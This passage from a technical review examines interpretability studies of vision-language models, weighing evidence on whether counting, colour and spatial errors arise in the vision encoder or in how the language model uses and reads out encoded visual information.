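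But the question asked for the object's usual colour, and the answers that depended on these heads gave it. A strawberry is usually red, whatever the colour of the one in the picture. The heads may therefore help the model follow the word "usually", without imposing an expectation when the question is about the picture. In the Qwen and LLaVA models, the heads attended less to the image and more to the text when the question asked for the usual colour, which fits this explanation. The experiment also includes only pictures for which a model answered both questions as requested, 73 of 467 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

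In this study, the picture overrode learned expectations more often than the reverse, which was the failure seen on VLMBias. When asked for an object's usual colour, the five models gave it more than 90% of the time with ordinary pictures. With recoloured pictures, they gave it only 17.7% to 55.7% of the time and tended to report the colour in the picture instead.

Lietzow and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison may partly reflect how the model responds to the two questions. To check this, they kept the question fixed and switched the picture between its original and altered colours. Zeroing the heads they found this way changed 1.8% to 40.6% of the image-based answers. They treat this as support for the same asymmetry, because 40.6% is well below 68%. In three of the five models, however, zeroing these heads changed more image-based answers than knowledge-based ones (40.6% and 1.4%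 in Qwen2.5-VL-3B), so reporting the image also depends on particular heads.

The original pattern extends beyond colour. With unusual scenes, such as a snowplow clearing sand, zeroing the promoting heads changed 38.1% to 59.3% of the knowledge-based answers and 3.7% to 14.3% of the image-based ones. These tests used only 17 to 33 pictures per model, and the questions were again explicit about whether to answer with what is generally true or what is in the picture.

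The ablation would be easy to run on the ostrich pairs because Zhou and colleagues used the same 3B model. If zeroing the nine heads made the model answer 3, the familiar count would have been overriding usable evidence. If the model still answered 2, these heads would not be the source of the error.

### When the rival answer is in the prompt

Some of the clearest reversals between layers occur when the rival answer comes from the prompt. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Get It Right, Then Get It Wrong*, gave models a picture, a short description containing one false statement, and a question about that detail. One picture shows a yellow banana that the description calls brown. The team applied the logit lens at every layer and computed

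log( P(visual answer) / P(text answer) )

which is positive when the visual answer is more probable. In LLaVA-1.6-7B, "yellow" reached first place at layers 19 to 21. "Brown" then took over, and "yellow" fell to about tenth place.

The team analysed only questions that a model answered correctly in all five trials with a true description, to separate such reversals from poor perception. But the true description contained the answer, so a model could pass this filter by reading the text. For example, the description for a question about a man's hair stated that his hair "appears to be gray".

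Across the layer where the word probabilities changed most sharply, the log ratio moved towards the text in 85% of the wrong cases and towards the image in 89% of the right ones. Much of this difference is inevitable when cases are grouped by outcome, since the text answer has to lead at the end of a wrong case and the visual answer at the end of a right one. The ratio's positive average in the early and middle layers of the wrong cases is more informative. But a positive ratio does not require a confident visual answer, because the ratio is the same for visual and text probabilities of 0.002 and 0.001 as for 0.6 and 0.3.

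Li and colleagues then tried to restore the earlier answer with a method called Conflict-Aware Layer Reference Decoding (CALRD). It finds the layer with the sharpest change, takes the most probable word there and computes

λ = c(1 − ρ)

where c is the word's probability at that layer and ρ is the fraction of this probability that remains at the last layer (at most 1). The method mixes the logits of the two layers, with weight λ on the earlier one and 1 − λ on the last. If "yellow" had a probability of 0.6 at the earlier layer and 0.06 at the end, ρ would be 0.1 and λ would be 0.54. If the word kept its probability, λ would be zero and the output would not change. CALRD needs no training and no information about which answer came from the image. It adds about 8% to the time LLaVA-1.5 takes per word-piece.

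The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the team's own benchmark when the models always choose the most probable word.

| Model | True description | False description | False description, with CALRD |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 50.7 | 39.6 | 44.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 38.7 | 36.2 | 41.9 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 54.9 | 42.4 | 49.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 81.2 | 65.6 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3-VL | 91.3 | 75.6 | 77.4 |

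CALRD helped every model. The largest gain in any setting was 9.4 points, for InstructBLIP on a set of yes/no questions with misleading text. These gains support the claim that earlier layers contain usable answers. But false descriptions lowered Qwen3-VL's score by 15.7 points, and CALRD recovered only 1.8 of them. They lowered LLaVA-1.5's score by only 2.5 points, and CALRD raised it by 5.7, so it must also have corrected other kinds of errors. CALRD also raised scores on a test of object presence in which no text contradicted the picture.

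A false sentence in the prompt also differs from a learned expectation, because models are normally supposed to use the information in a prompt. In *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025) made clear which source the model should use. They paired pictures with contradictory captions, such as a dog with "A photo of a cat", and asked either what was in the image or what the caption said. On a dataset of everyday photographs, linear probes recovered both the image's label and the caption's label with high accuracy after the early layers in all the models tested, whichever source the question named.

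The models still confused the two sources, but not always in favour of the text. InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision often reported the image when asked for the caption. Qwen2.5-VL often reported the caption when asked about the image, but mainly on two datasets whose images are only 32 pixels wide. With larger photographs, it reported either source well. Which source a model reports therefore seems to depend on the model and on how clear the picture is.

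Hua and colleagues also measured how well the last-layer states clustered by each source's label. The model was more accurate the more clearly these states clustered by the requested source than by the other, with a correlation of 0.94. Multiplying the output of one head in layer 11 of Qwen2.5-VL by ten improved the model's answers about both sources on nearly all the datasets. This head helps to select the requested source, so the improvement suggests that some errors come from weak selection rather than a bias towards text.

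### Expectations from wording and from a drawing

The wording of a sentence can create an expectation without stating anything false. In *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models to fill in a blank in a caption, such as "Some women are playing __ on the beach". In the picture the women are playing soccer and some men are playing volleyball, but the text alone makes "volleyball" likely. They also asked yes/no questions about the picture, such as whether the women were playing soccer and whether they were playing volleyball.

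Even when a model answered all of these questions correctly, it filled in the blank less accurately if the text alone very strongly favoured a wrong word. Accuracy fell by 1.8 to 7.8 percentage points across the five models. The model with the largest drop made 1 error in 43 captions with weaker expectations and 10 errors in 99 captions with very strong ones. A strong expectation can apparently override evidence that the model is able to report, but it did so in at most about a tenth of these cases.

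Fang and colleagues also reworded captions to weaken the expectation while keeping the meaning, for example by replacing "holding up to her" with "holding in front of her". They selected 100 pairs of original and reworded captions for each model and found that the rewording could change the word the model filled in, even though the model still answered the questions about the picture correctly. They present these pairs as proof that such cases occur, not as an estimate of how common they are. Rewording a caption can also affect the answer for reasons unrelated to the expectation.

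When a model filled in the expected wrong word, it often also failed a direct question. Gemma 3 4B correctly answered "no" to questions such as "Are the women playing volleyball?" in only 16.1% of these cases, compared with 59.8% of cases where adding the picture had corrected its text-only guess. The model did much better on questions whose right answer was "yes", but a tendency to answer "yes" would produce the same result. Many of these errors may therefore reflect poor evidence about who was doing what, rather than clear evidence that an expectation overrode at the end.

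*Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion* (Watanabe, Ueda and colleagues, 2026) describes a case with no familiar object in the drawing, where the right answer leads in a model's middle layers but loses to a wrong one by the last. A short sloping line points at the topmost of 11 dots, but people choose a lower one, on average between the fourth and fifth from the top. Qwen2.5-VL-32B's average choice was 5.22, counting from the top. Linear probes trained on similar drawings predicted the right dot from the output of the model's vision encoder with an average error of 0.61 dots. In the language model, the logit lens gave the right numeral, "1", the highest probability of any digit around layers 35 to 45 of 64, peaking at 0.4 to 0.5. At the last layer, the probability of "1" was 0.04, and "5" led with 0.29.

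Watanabe and colleagues suggest that the model learned a human perceptual bias from people's descriptions of pictures. None of the four models they asked could name the illusion, so the model was probably not relying on a memorised explanation of it. But they tested only one drawing, whose right answer is always 1, and "1" could be the leading answer in the middle layers for reasons unrelated to the line. When the question asked for the dot's number from the bottom, where the right answer is 11, Qwen2.5-VL-32B averaged 5.40. A habit of choosing a number near the middle would also explain why it gave a number near five whichever end it counted from.

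### An override or a contest between weak signals

For the counting errors, a simple calculation shows how little the image contributes to the final answer. Suppose that the learned expectation favours 2 legs by b logits and the visible legs favour the count in the picture by s logits. The margin of 3 over 2 is then −b − s for the ordinary ostrich and −b + s for the edited one, so the edit changes it by 2s. Zhou and colleagues measured an average change of 0.301, so s is about 0.15. On its own, this would make the pictured count only 1.16 times as likely as the other, and a slightly stronger expectation of 2 legs would be enough to make the model answer 2 for the edited picture. However, the late coupling slope of 0.876 is almost three times the average change, so the edit evidently changes the output much more in some pairs than in others.

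The late layers could therefore produce the familiar answers by combining a weak visual signal with a modest expectation, without any powerful override. Confident probe readings from the middle layers do not rule this out, because a probe can easily classify a signal that contributes almost nothing to the model's logits.

*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* provides better evidence for the override view. In that study, the early visual evidence was about equally strong whether a model then followed the image or its prior. But the connection between that evidence and the answer could still be weak.

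When Lietzow and colleagues asked about the colour of a recoloured object in the picture, all five models were right at least 86% of the time, although they had learned the usual colours. One of them, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, counted correctly on only 6 of the 197 edited images. If its late layers generally imposed familiar answers, it should also often call a blue strawberry red. The visual signal is stronger for colour, which fills many patches and can be reported directly, whereas a third leg is a small detail that the model has to include in a count. For most of the counting errors, the evidence fits a weak visual signal losing to a somewhat stronger expectation better than it fits the model overriding an answer it had already settled on. A late reversal is better documented for false descriptions, as with the banana, where the right word led in the model's own vocabulary before the word from the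 prompt displaced it.

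## Where the count is lost when a model miscounts

To count objects, a model has to detect each one, combine the detections into a total and state it as a number. Researchers can test these steps separately on simple drawings, so counting is a good way to compare the four explanations. Plain dots also have no usual number, unlike the legs of an animal in an edited image, so the model's expectations about the subject cannot explain the errors.

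Models miscount even simple drawings. In *Counting Circuits*, Che, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on images of up to ten black dots on a white background. The model gave the correct number for 76.1% of the images and was within one of it for 96.2%. When the images showed coloured polygons instead, it gave the correct number for 53.7%.

### Boards with more stones than the training images

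Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, trained a very small VLM from scratch, so they knew exactly which numbers appeared in its training images and which appeared only in its training text. Its vision encoder and language model have two layers each. The model has to count the black stones in images of 19-by-19 Go boards, with black and white stones at random positions. The number of white stones differs from the number of black ones by up to 30, so the total area covered by stones does not reveal the answer. Each stone fills exactly one image patch, so each board becomes 361 visual tokens, one for each point.

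The language model first learned to count a letter in strings of 361 characters, where the letter appeared up to 99 times. The whole VLM then trained on boards with up to 49 black stones while continuing the text exercises, so it practised counts from 50 to 99 only in text.

After training, the model counted up to 99 letters and up to 49 stones with 100% accuracy. With 50 or more stones, its accuracy was 0%.

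To find out whether the encoder had missed the extra stones, Pang and colleagues trained a linear probe to classify a single encoder vector as "black stone" or "no black stone", using only boards with up to 49 black stones. They then applied it to all 361 vectors of a board and added up the results:

N_H = f(z₁) + f(z₂) + … + f(z₃₆₁)

Here z_i is the encoder's vector for point i, and f(z_i) is 1 if the probe detects a black stone and 0 otherwise. They call N_H the hidden number and compare it with the true number N_G and the model's stated number N_P:

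vision gap = |N_H − N_G|, language gap = |N_H − N_P|

On a board with 75 black stones, the probe detects a stone at 75 points, so N_H is 75 and the vision gap is |75 − 75| = 0. If the model answers 49, one of its typical wrong answers, the language gap is |75 − 49| = 26. Pang and colleagues found a vision gap of practically zero on boards with up to 120 black stones, while the language gap rose sharply at 50 stones.

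The other typical wrong answers were small numbers, such as 5 and 6, and empty outputs. Pang and colleagues interpret all of these as a return to memorised answers. But the small numbers could also arise because the model writes numbers one digit at a time. No training board had 50 or more black stones, so a correct answer that began with 5 always ended there. On a board with 53 stones, the model might correctly write 5 as the first digit and then stop. Sorting these answers by the true number of stones would test this. If most of the 5s came from boards with 50 to 59 stones, the model would have a better estimate of the total than its 0% accuracy suggests.

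### Who does the adding

The main objection to the claim that the model holds a hidden number is that the researchers' formula does the adding. The probe classifies one point at a time, so the measurement does not require the model to hold a total. The formula would also reach 75 without a neural network, using a rule that marks each point whose patch is mostly black. The vision gap of zero therefore shows that the encoder represents each stone separately, which is evidence against the view that it lacks the information needed to answer. It does not show that any state in the model represents the number 75.

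Pang and colleagues also trained probes at every layer of the encoder and the language model and tested them on boards with 50 to 99 stones. The probes were 100% accurate at every layer, and the team concludes that the last layer encodes the exact total. However, the paper describes these probes as an extension of the earlier method, which classifies each visual token separately. If so, the researchers again added up the classifications themselves, and the accuracy of the later-layer probes does not show that the model encodes the total. That accuracy is also unsurprising, because a token that represents a black stone when it enters the language model can easily still do so two layers later.

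A better test would train a probe to predict the total from the final prompt token's vector on boards with up to 49 stones, then test it on larger boards. To succeed, the probe would need that single vector to contain the total.

The matching test comes closer to answering the objection. Pang and colleagues gave the model a board and a string of letters and trained it to output "True" if the number of stones equalled the number of letters. The training boards again had at most 49 black stones. Accuracy was above 70% for 50 to 99 stones (chance is 50%), but it began to decline in the middle of that range and fell to chance at 100 and above. No outside formula adds the stones in this test, so some measure of their total must affect the output.

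That measure could be rough. The board and the string both have 361 positions, so a head that attends equally to all of them could compare the proportions of stones and letters, which are about 0.208 for 75 and 0.235 for 85. The paper does not state how much the numbers differed in the unequal pairs, but if they usually differed by ten or more, a rough comparison would be enough to exceed 70%. However, if a model with a rough total of 75 could express totals as numbers, it should answer with a number in the seventies. Answers of 49 and empty outputs therefore suggest that models also fail to express the total as a number on large boards.

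### The masking test and the attention heads

To check that the model uses the tokens the probe identifies, Pang and colleagues blocked attention to the tokens of one to five black stones. If the model counts from these tokens, its answer should fall by exactly the number of blocked stones. It did so almost every time for up to three stones and slightly less reliably for four. For five, the paper reports 77.2% in the text and 73.25% in a caption. The team attributes this lower rate to attention being disturbed when so many tokens are missing.

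The test used only boards with up to 49 stones, which the model counted perfectly. It confirms that successful counting depends on the tokens at the stones' positions, but it cannot show what happens to the same information on a board with 75 stones.

Pang and colleagues also investigated why the model's skill with letters did not transfer to stones. For stones and letters separately, they switched off the language model's attention heads one after another to find the smallest set that preserved the right answer. The two sets had no head in common in 73.58% of cases. The team takes this as support for a "fractured magnitude hypothesis", in which the model represents visual and textual quantities separately, with no shared representation of number.

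However, the language model has only four attention heads, two in each layer. If each task needed one head, chosen at random, the two tasks would use different heads 75% of the time. The result could therefore be close to what chance would produce, depending on how many heads the sets contained. The accuracies clearly show the failure to transfer, but the head comparison does little to explain it.

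### Qwen3-VL-32B on smaller boards

The small model failed in a range where its training had never linked a board to a number. Large VLMs have presumably seen many images of six or twelve objects captioned with the number, so their errors could have a different cause. Pang and colleagues repeated the main tests with Qwen3-VL-32B, an open model with about 32 billion parameters. They used boards of 6 by 6 points with up to 20 black stones, again with one visual token for each stone. They report that other open models could not count reliably on this task, even below ten.

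Accuracy fell sharply above five stones and approached zero at 15, while accuracy on the corresponding letter strings stayed above 50%. The vision gap was below 0.1 stones on average. Probes for the stones were 99.4% accurate on the encoder's output and over 99% accurate in the first 40 language-model layers, with a mild decline in the last 20 or so. These probes don't answer the objection about adding, but the small vision gap shows that the encoder of a large, widely used model distinguishes the stones from one another.

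Pang and colleagues conclude that Qwen3-VL, like the small model, has the right total but fails to express it. The errors fit at least as well with the explanation that the model never computed an exact total. For letters, wrong answers were usually off by one. For stones, they spread widely around the true number, which the team describes as typical of estimation. A model without an exact total would produce this scatter, which would not necessarily appear if the model had the total and only failed to name it.

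The prompt also asked for a count of each row before the final answer. A row has at most six stones, so the model should have needed only to count a few stones at a time and add the results. Comparing its row counts with the board would show whether the errors came from locating the stones in each row or from adding up the rows.

### Totals that the model itself can read

*Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Hasani, Izadi et al., 2025) offers better evidence that a VLM forms a total. It studies Qwen2.5-VL-7B on drawings of one to nine simple shapes. Its method, CountScope, copies the state of a visual token from a drawing into a placeholder in a much simpler prompt that then asks for the number of items. The model's own layers process the copied state and produce a number, so the method needs no trained probe and no addition outside the model.

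When Hasani and colleagues copied single regions, the model often answered with the total for the whole drawing, even when the region was empty background. In the largest images, which were 10 by 10 patches, the correct total had an average probability of 0.61 with background patches and 0.42 with patches showing an object. In the smallest images, which were 3 by 3 patches and had little free space, the figures were 0.44 and 0.48. An empty patch contains no object, so its state must include information from elsewhere in the image.

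The states around successive objects also behaved like a running count. Copying the states around the first, second and third objects, in the order the language model processes them, made 1, 2 and 3 the most probable answers, respectively. The fourth object fit this pattern less well, giving 4 a probability of 0.34 and 5 a probability of 0.49. The fifth gave 5 a probability of 0.76. The causal mask makes such a count possible, and the exchange of information between patches in the vision encoder also contributes.

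To confirm that the model uses these states in ordinary counting, Hasani and colleagues set the states of all the visual tokens to zero. The probability of the right number fell by an average of 0.65, compared with 0.05 when they did the same to the question tokens. They also replaced the visual tokens' states with those from a drawing that had a different number of objects, and the model's answer usually matched the number in the new drawing.

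Che and colleagues traced how the count then reaches the answer in the same model. They applied activation patching to 100 pairs of dot images that differ only in the number of dots, such as three and five, patching one group of tokens at a time and measuring how often the model's answer switched. Before layer 15, patching the visual tokens reliably switched the answer. From layer 15 on, the effect of patching them dropped sharply, while the effect of patching the last prompt token rose and peaked at layer 23. In a logit lens analysis of the last prompt token, the right number entered the ten most probable words between layers 19 and 26 and ranked first at layers 27 and 28, the last two.

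Copying the question tokens had almost no effect at any layer, so the count of dots seems to pass directly from the visual tokens to the last prompt token, unlike in the yes/no questions that Abhinandan and colleagues tested in Qwen3-VL-8B. If the count moves in a similar way in Qwen3-VL-32B, the earlier doubt about late-layer states at image positions also applies to that model's stone probes.

The two studies describe how a count reaches the answer when the model counts correctly, but this process may work less well for larger numbers. Hasani and colleagues found the VLM less sensitive beyond five objects, while the text-only model they tested handled lists of up to ten. When Che and colleagues plotted the model's states in two dimensions, images with up to four dots formed separate clusters, and larger numbers increasingly overlapped. Separate groups of high-dimensional states can appear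 to overlap in a two-dimensional plot, so the plot alone does not prove that the model confuses the larger numbers.

### The last layer and the output layer

In *[De|Re]constructing VLMs' Reasoning in Counting*, Alghisi, Roccabruna and colleagues (2025) looked for the failure at the end of the network. They drew one to nine identical shapes on a black 9-by-9 grid and asked five VLMs to choose the number of shapes from a list. They then trained linear classifiers to predict that number from the states at each layer.

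In LLaVA-OneVision, a classifier that predicted the count from the final prompt token's last-layer state was almost perfect, while the model's own accuracy was about 30 points lower. The other VLMs showed similar gaps. Only the output layer lies between this state and the answer, so Alghisi and colleagues conclude that it is the main source of the errors.

A encoder probe's low accuracy is weak evidence that the encoder lacks the count. In PaliGemma 2, a linear classifier on the averaged encoder vectors was right only 51% of the time, while classifiers inside the language model were right up to 99% of the time. The encoder must have supplied evidence that the first classifier missed, as with Ovis2.5 and the distant pedestrians. PaliGemma 2 also counted more accurately than the other models, at 74.9%.

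Che and colleagues object that such drawings are too simple for probes to be informative, because a linear probe can exceed 99% before the VLM has processed the input. For example, when identical shapes appear on a plain background, the coloured area grows in proportion to their number, so a probe could read the area even if the model hasn't counted anything.

The near-perfect scores may instead come from memorisation. Alghisi and colleagues created each arrangement in 24 versions, differing only in the objects' shape and colour, and trained and tested the classifiers on different thirds of the data. Unless they kept all versions of an arrangement in the same third, a classifier could have memorised the number that went with each arrangement in training and given the same number for other versions in the test.

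Their fine-tuning experiment avoids this problem. They retrained only the output layer on ten other kinds of objects in different positions, then tested it on the original drawings. The output layer is a linear classifier, so this test measures how well a linear rule for the count carries over to new drawings. They also retrained the layer separately on photographs. The table shows the accuracy on drawings and the gain on photographs.

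| Model | Drawings, before (%) | Drawings, after (%) | Gain on photographs (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3 | 52.3 | 73.5 | 3.4 |
| LLaVA-Interleave | 45.7 | 66.6 | 4.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 67.5 | 81.1 | 3.6 |
| PaliGemma 2 | 74.9 | 89.3 | 7.6 |
| Qwen2-VL | 64.7 | 80.1 | 3.0 |

Retraining the output layer reduced errors on drawings by 39% to 57%. In the corrected cases, the last state evidently contained enough information for a linear readout, but the original output layer misread it. The reduction is smaller than the probe results implied. If a linear rule could recover almost every count, the retrained layer should have eliminated nearly all the errors, though more training data might have narrowed the gap.

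Some of the gain may also come from correcting a preference for certain digits. When the prompt listed the options, the models did better on nine objects than on six, seven or eight. Without the list, this advantage disappeared, and PaliGemma 2 and InternVL3 became about four points more accurate overall. Retraining did not fully remove the advantage for nine, so the output layer is not its only cause.

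On photographs, the average gain of 4.5 points corresponds to about a tenth of the errors. The output layer therefore seems to account for a large share of the errors on simple drawings but a small share on realistic images, where objects overlap and the model has to distinguish the objects it is counting from other kinds.

### Separate probes for the true count, the stated count and the error

If the output layer reads the wrong part of the state, the true count and the model's stated count should lie along different directions. *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues, 2026) tested this in InternVL2 with 1B and 4B parameters and Qwen3-VL with 2B and 8B. The researchers made four sets of drawings of one to nine objects, with uniform or mixed colours and shapes, and added photographs from the CountBench benchmark.

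El-Shangiti and colleagues trained separate probes on the final prompt token at each layer to predict the true count, the number the model will state, and whether the model will be wrong. Most of the count probes scored above 80% on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, and they were nearly perfect for Qwen3-VL-8B. A probe that represents the count as a single weighted sum did much worse, especially in later layers. The true-count probes reached their best scores in earlier layers than the stated-count probes, so the researchers infer that the models encode the right count well before they produce an answer.

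Probes for the count that InternVL2-1B stated reached only 60% to 65% accuracy at every layer. If the model produces its number directly from the final prompt token, a linear classifier at the last layer should predict that number almost perfectly, because the output layer is itself a linear classifier. Either the probes had too little training data or the model produced the number at a later position. In the second case, the state of the final prompt token would be less closely connected with the answer than the study assumes.

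To compare the directions, El-Shangiti and colleagues measured the overlap between the spaces spanned by the weight vectors of the true-count and stated-count probes. The overlap score is the average of the canonical correlations, which for two single directions is the absolute cosine of the angle between them. A score of 1 means the spaces are the same, and 0 means they are at right angles. The score was near zero for the nonlinear probes and higher, but still limited, for the linear ones. The team concludes that the models encode the right count along directions that are only weakly connected to the output.

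This comparison needs a control. On one set of drawings, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 92.3% of the questions correctly, so its true-count and stated-count probes were trained on almost the same labels. Any large difference between them would come from the remaining 7.7% or from chance in training. A network with many inputs can solve the same problem with many different weights, so even two probes for the true count could differ if they started from different random values. Measuring the overlap between two such probes would show how low an overlap score must be to indicate a real misalignment.

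### Steering towards the right number

El-Shangiti and colleagues then changed the state itself. They added a direction to the final prompt token of InternVL2-1B at the layer where the true-count probe worked best:

d = (w_y − w_ŷ) / ‖w_y − w_ŷ‖

Here y is the true count, ŷ is the number the model first gave, and w_y and w_ŷ are the probe's weight vectors for those numbers. If the model answered 6 for a drawing of 7 objects, the change pushed the state from 6 towards 7. Accuracy rose from about 27% to 46% on drawings with mixed colours and shapes, and by 6 to 8 points on two other sets. Random directions left accuracy unchanged or lowered it, and very strong steering in the probe's direction was also harmful.

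The researchers built this direction from the true label, so they supplied the right answer. The experiment shows that moving the state along the probe's direction for "7" can make the model answer 7, but not that the model contained the 7 beforehand. The same method might make it answer 4 if the researchers chose 4 as the target.

The added vectors were also large. The method scales them by α‖x‖/√n, where x is the state, n is the number of entries in x, and α ranged from 5 to 65. For a state with 900 entries, α = 30 would give the added vector the same norm as the state.

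The experiment would be more informative if the researchers used the number that the probe predicts for each drawing instead of the true label. Any improvement would then have to come from information in the model's own state or from what the probe learned in training.

### Asking again when a detector predicts an error

The practical method in *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* works without the true label for a new image. When the error probe predicted a mistake, the researchers asked the question again, giving the model its first answer and saying it was definitely wrong. This raised accuracy by 5.3 points on average and by 15.6 at most. For comparison, they also tried repeating every question, and repeating as many randomly chosen questions as the probe had flagged. The table shows some of the results as percentages of correct answers.

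| Model and images | First answer | All repeated | Random ones repeated | Flagged ones repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-4B, mixed colours and shapes | 34.6 | 50.9 | 45.7 | 50.2 |
| InternVL2-1B, mixed colours and shapes | 26.5 | 23.5 | 24.0 | 31.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, mixed colours and shapes | 71.5 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 72.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, one colour and mixed shapes | 67.0 | 77.5 | 71.9 | 77.5 |
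| Qwen3-VL-8B, CountBench photographs | 79.9 | 89.0 | 81.1 | 88.6 |

Little of the largest gain, 15.6 points for InternVL2-4B, came from the detector. Repeating every question worked slightly better than using the detector to choose which ones to repeat, and repeating random questions gained 11.1 points. The detector mattered more for InternVL2-1B, which often changed correct answers when told they were wrong.

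The second prompt also rules out one answer, so these gains are not evidence that the models recovered a count they had already encoded. If a detector correctly flags an error, a random choice among the other eight numbers is right 12.5% of the time. InternVL2-1B corrected 8% to 11% of its flagged errors on three of the four sets of drawings, which is no better than guessing.

Qwen3-VL-8B corrected 25% to 61% of its errors, but its errors are probably easier to fix. In the dot test by Che and colleagues, about four fifths of its wrong answers were off by one. Moving each wrong answer up or down by one at random would correct about 40% of them.

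El-Shangiti and colleagues warn that an error probe trained on the vision encoder can predict errors by recognising clutter, without any sign that the model is about to fail on that particular image. The models make more mistakes on images with many objects, and such images are also more cluttered. The same concern applies to their probes on the final prompt token, where a high count could predict an error. Testing the detectors separately on images with the same number of objects would remove this shortcut.

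### Small totals and large ones

The encoder is unlikely to cause counting errors in simple drawings. Even a two-layer encoder kept 120 stones distinct, and the probe on Qwen3-VL-32B's encoder was off by less than 0.1 stones on average. Pang and colleagues note that hidden or camouflaged objects in photographs could cause detection errors that their boards rule out.

For images with up to nine objects, the evidence suggests that the count reaches the end of the language model in a form that the output layer decodes wrongly. Qwen2.5-VL-7B computes small totals at the visual tokens and passes them to the last prompt token. In other VLMs, a new output layer corrects about half of the errors on drawings without any change to the states it reads, so in those cases the states already held the information needed for the correct count.

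Larger counts fit the view that the language model leaves readable information unused. The stones are easy to read one by one, but no experiment has shown that a VLM combines 15 or 75 of them into an exact total, and the wide scatter of Qwen3-VL-32B's answers suggests that it only estimates. These are still utilization failures under Veikherman and colleagues' definition, because the encoder supplied the evidence, but the model may never have worked out an exact total to report.

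## Whether an encoded position reaches the answer

Probes can often recover an object's position from a VLM's internal states, yet models still confuse left and right. To test whether an encoded position affects the answer, researchers change the state that encodes it.

### Two clouds of dots

A model can guess where objects are in an ordinary photograph from where they usually are. Cups, for example, usually stand on tables. *Sophon* (Gazak, Swindle and Fletcher, 2026) removes such clues. Each picture shows a cloud of 30 to 60 blue dots and a red copy of it on a plain grid. The copy is shifted, resized or rotated. The questions are whether the clouds are aligned, which of two pictures shows the better alignment, which way the red dots should move, or by how much.

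Three open models of about 7B parameters averaged between 47.7% and 52.1% on the dots, close to chance. One of them, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scored 88.8% on BLINK's spatial questions about photographs. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 77% to 83% on the dots. Thirty untrained people scored 84% to 94% on seven of the eight groups of questions and 71% on the eighth.

An average near 50% can result from very different behaviour. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered "counterclockwise" to all 200 questions about the direction of a rotation, which requires no information from the picture and is right about half the time. The 32B version averaged 54.7%, but scored 91.5% on shifts along a line and 48.2% on the direction of rotations.

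Gazak and colleagues then trained linear probes on five vision encoders, including CLIP, DINOv2 and SigLIP, to predict the direction of the change. At the best layer, the probes were right 83% to 85% of the time. They were almost perfect for shifts and changes of size (97% to 100%) but much less accurate for rotations (57% to 78%). The encoders clearly provide the information needed to identify the direction of shifts and size changes.

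As a further control, the team replaced the picture with a list of the dots' coordinates. For dots on a line, LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy rose from 47% to 89% on whether the clouds were aligned and from 41% to 85% on which way to move the red dots. But the text makes the task much easier, because the lists are sorted and the model can find the direction of a shift by comparing the first number in each. The control shows that LLaVA-NeXT understands the questions and can compare written numbers, but not that it could make the same comparison between visual tokens.

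### Why a linear probe may miss a rotation

The weak probe results for rotation do not prove that the encoders miss it. Let R and B be the amounts of red and blue in a patch, and let x be the patch's horizontal position. The sum

Σ x · (R − B)

over all patches is positive if the red cloud lies to the right of the blue one. This is a weighted sum of the patches' contents, which a linear probe can compute. Replacing x with the distance from the centre gives a similar sum for a change of size.

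A rotation about the centre changes neither the dots' distances from it nor, on average over many random clouds, their horizontal or vertical positions. To find its direction, one has to match each red dot with its blue counterpart. If a blue dot is at (x, y), measured from the centre, and its red copy is at (x′, y′), then

x·y′ − y·x′ = (x² + y²) · sin θ

where θ is the angle of rotation, positive for counterclockwise. The left side multiplies blue coordinates by red ones, so no weighted sum of the patches' contents can compute it. The encoder's own layers may do some of the matching, which would explain why some probes do better than chance. The remaining errors could mean that the encoder blurs the dots' positions, or only that nothing in the encoder has matched the pairs. A nonlinear probe with access to the separate patches could distinguish these cases.

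The whole model may lack the matching step. After Gazak and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 1,000 rotation examples, its accuracy on the direction of rotations was still 51%.

### The signal at the last layer

Gazak and colleagues trained linear probes on the language model's final prompt token to distinguish left from right. In all four open models they tested this way, the probes were right 80% to 86% of the time at the last layer, while the models' own answers were near chance. Removing the answer options from the prompt changed the probes' accuracy by less than three percentage points. The researchers conclude that the spatial signal reaches the answer position intact but the models fail to convert it into the right word. They call this failure a "readout-routing bottleneck".

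Their fine-tuning results make this explanation doubtful. If a linear probe can separate left from right in the last state, a retrained output layer, which is also linear, should be able to do the same. In Qwen2.5-VL, retraining the output layer alone produced only 10% to 19% of the gain from fine-tuning. In all four models, training just the last five layers produced at most 17% of the gain from training the whole language model, and the choice between left and right stayed at chance. Training only the earlier language-model layers produced nearly the full gain in three models, and in Qwen2.5-VL it worked better than training all the layers.

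The last layers had the same training examples, so a shortage of data does not easily explain their failure. The probes' signal at the final prompt token may be less reliable than it appears. The probes also did about equally well at every depth tested. This is surprising because the question tokens in Qwen2.5-VL-7B attend to the picture mainly in layers 7 to 18, and the final token would normally need those layers to collect the evidence.

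The fine-tuning results nevertheless support the broader claim that the models fail to use information from the encoder. With the encoder frozen, training the earlier language-model layers on 1,000 examples raised accuracy to 82–86% in three of the models. The visual tokens therefore contained enough evidence for most of these answers. Before fine-tuning, the models seem to have lacked a step in the middle of the language model that compares the two clouds, rather than a final step that puts the answer into words.

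Two other findings are weaker evidence than they seem. When a base model answered wrongly, the right word was typically its second choice, but a model that merely restricted itself to the two options named in the question would produce the same result. Gazak and colleagues also found that the direction along which a probe separates left from right was nearly perpendicular (81° to 88°) to the direction that raises the score of "left" over "right" in the output layer. The two directions were still nearly perpendicular in fine-tuned models that chose correctly more than 90% of the time, so a near-right angle between a decodable direction and an output direction is not a sign of a fault. The same caution applies to the misalignment that El-Shangiti and colleagues reported for counts.

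### How a position becomes attached to a word

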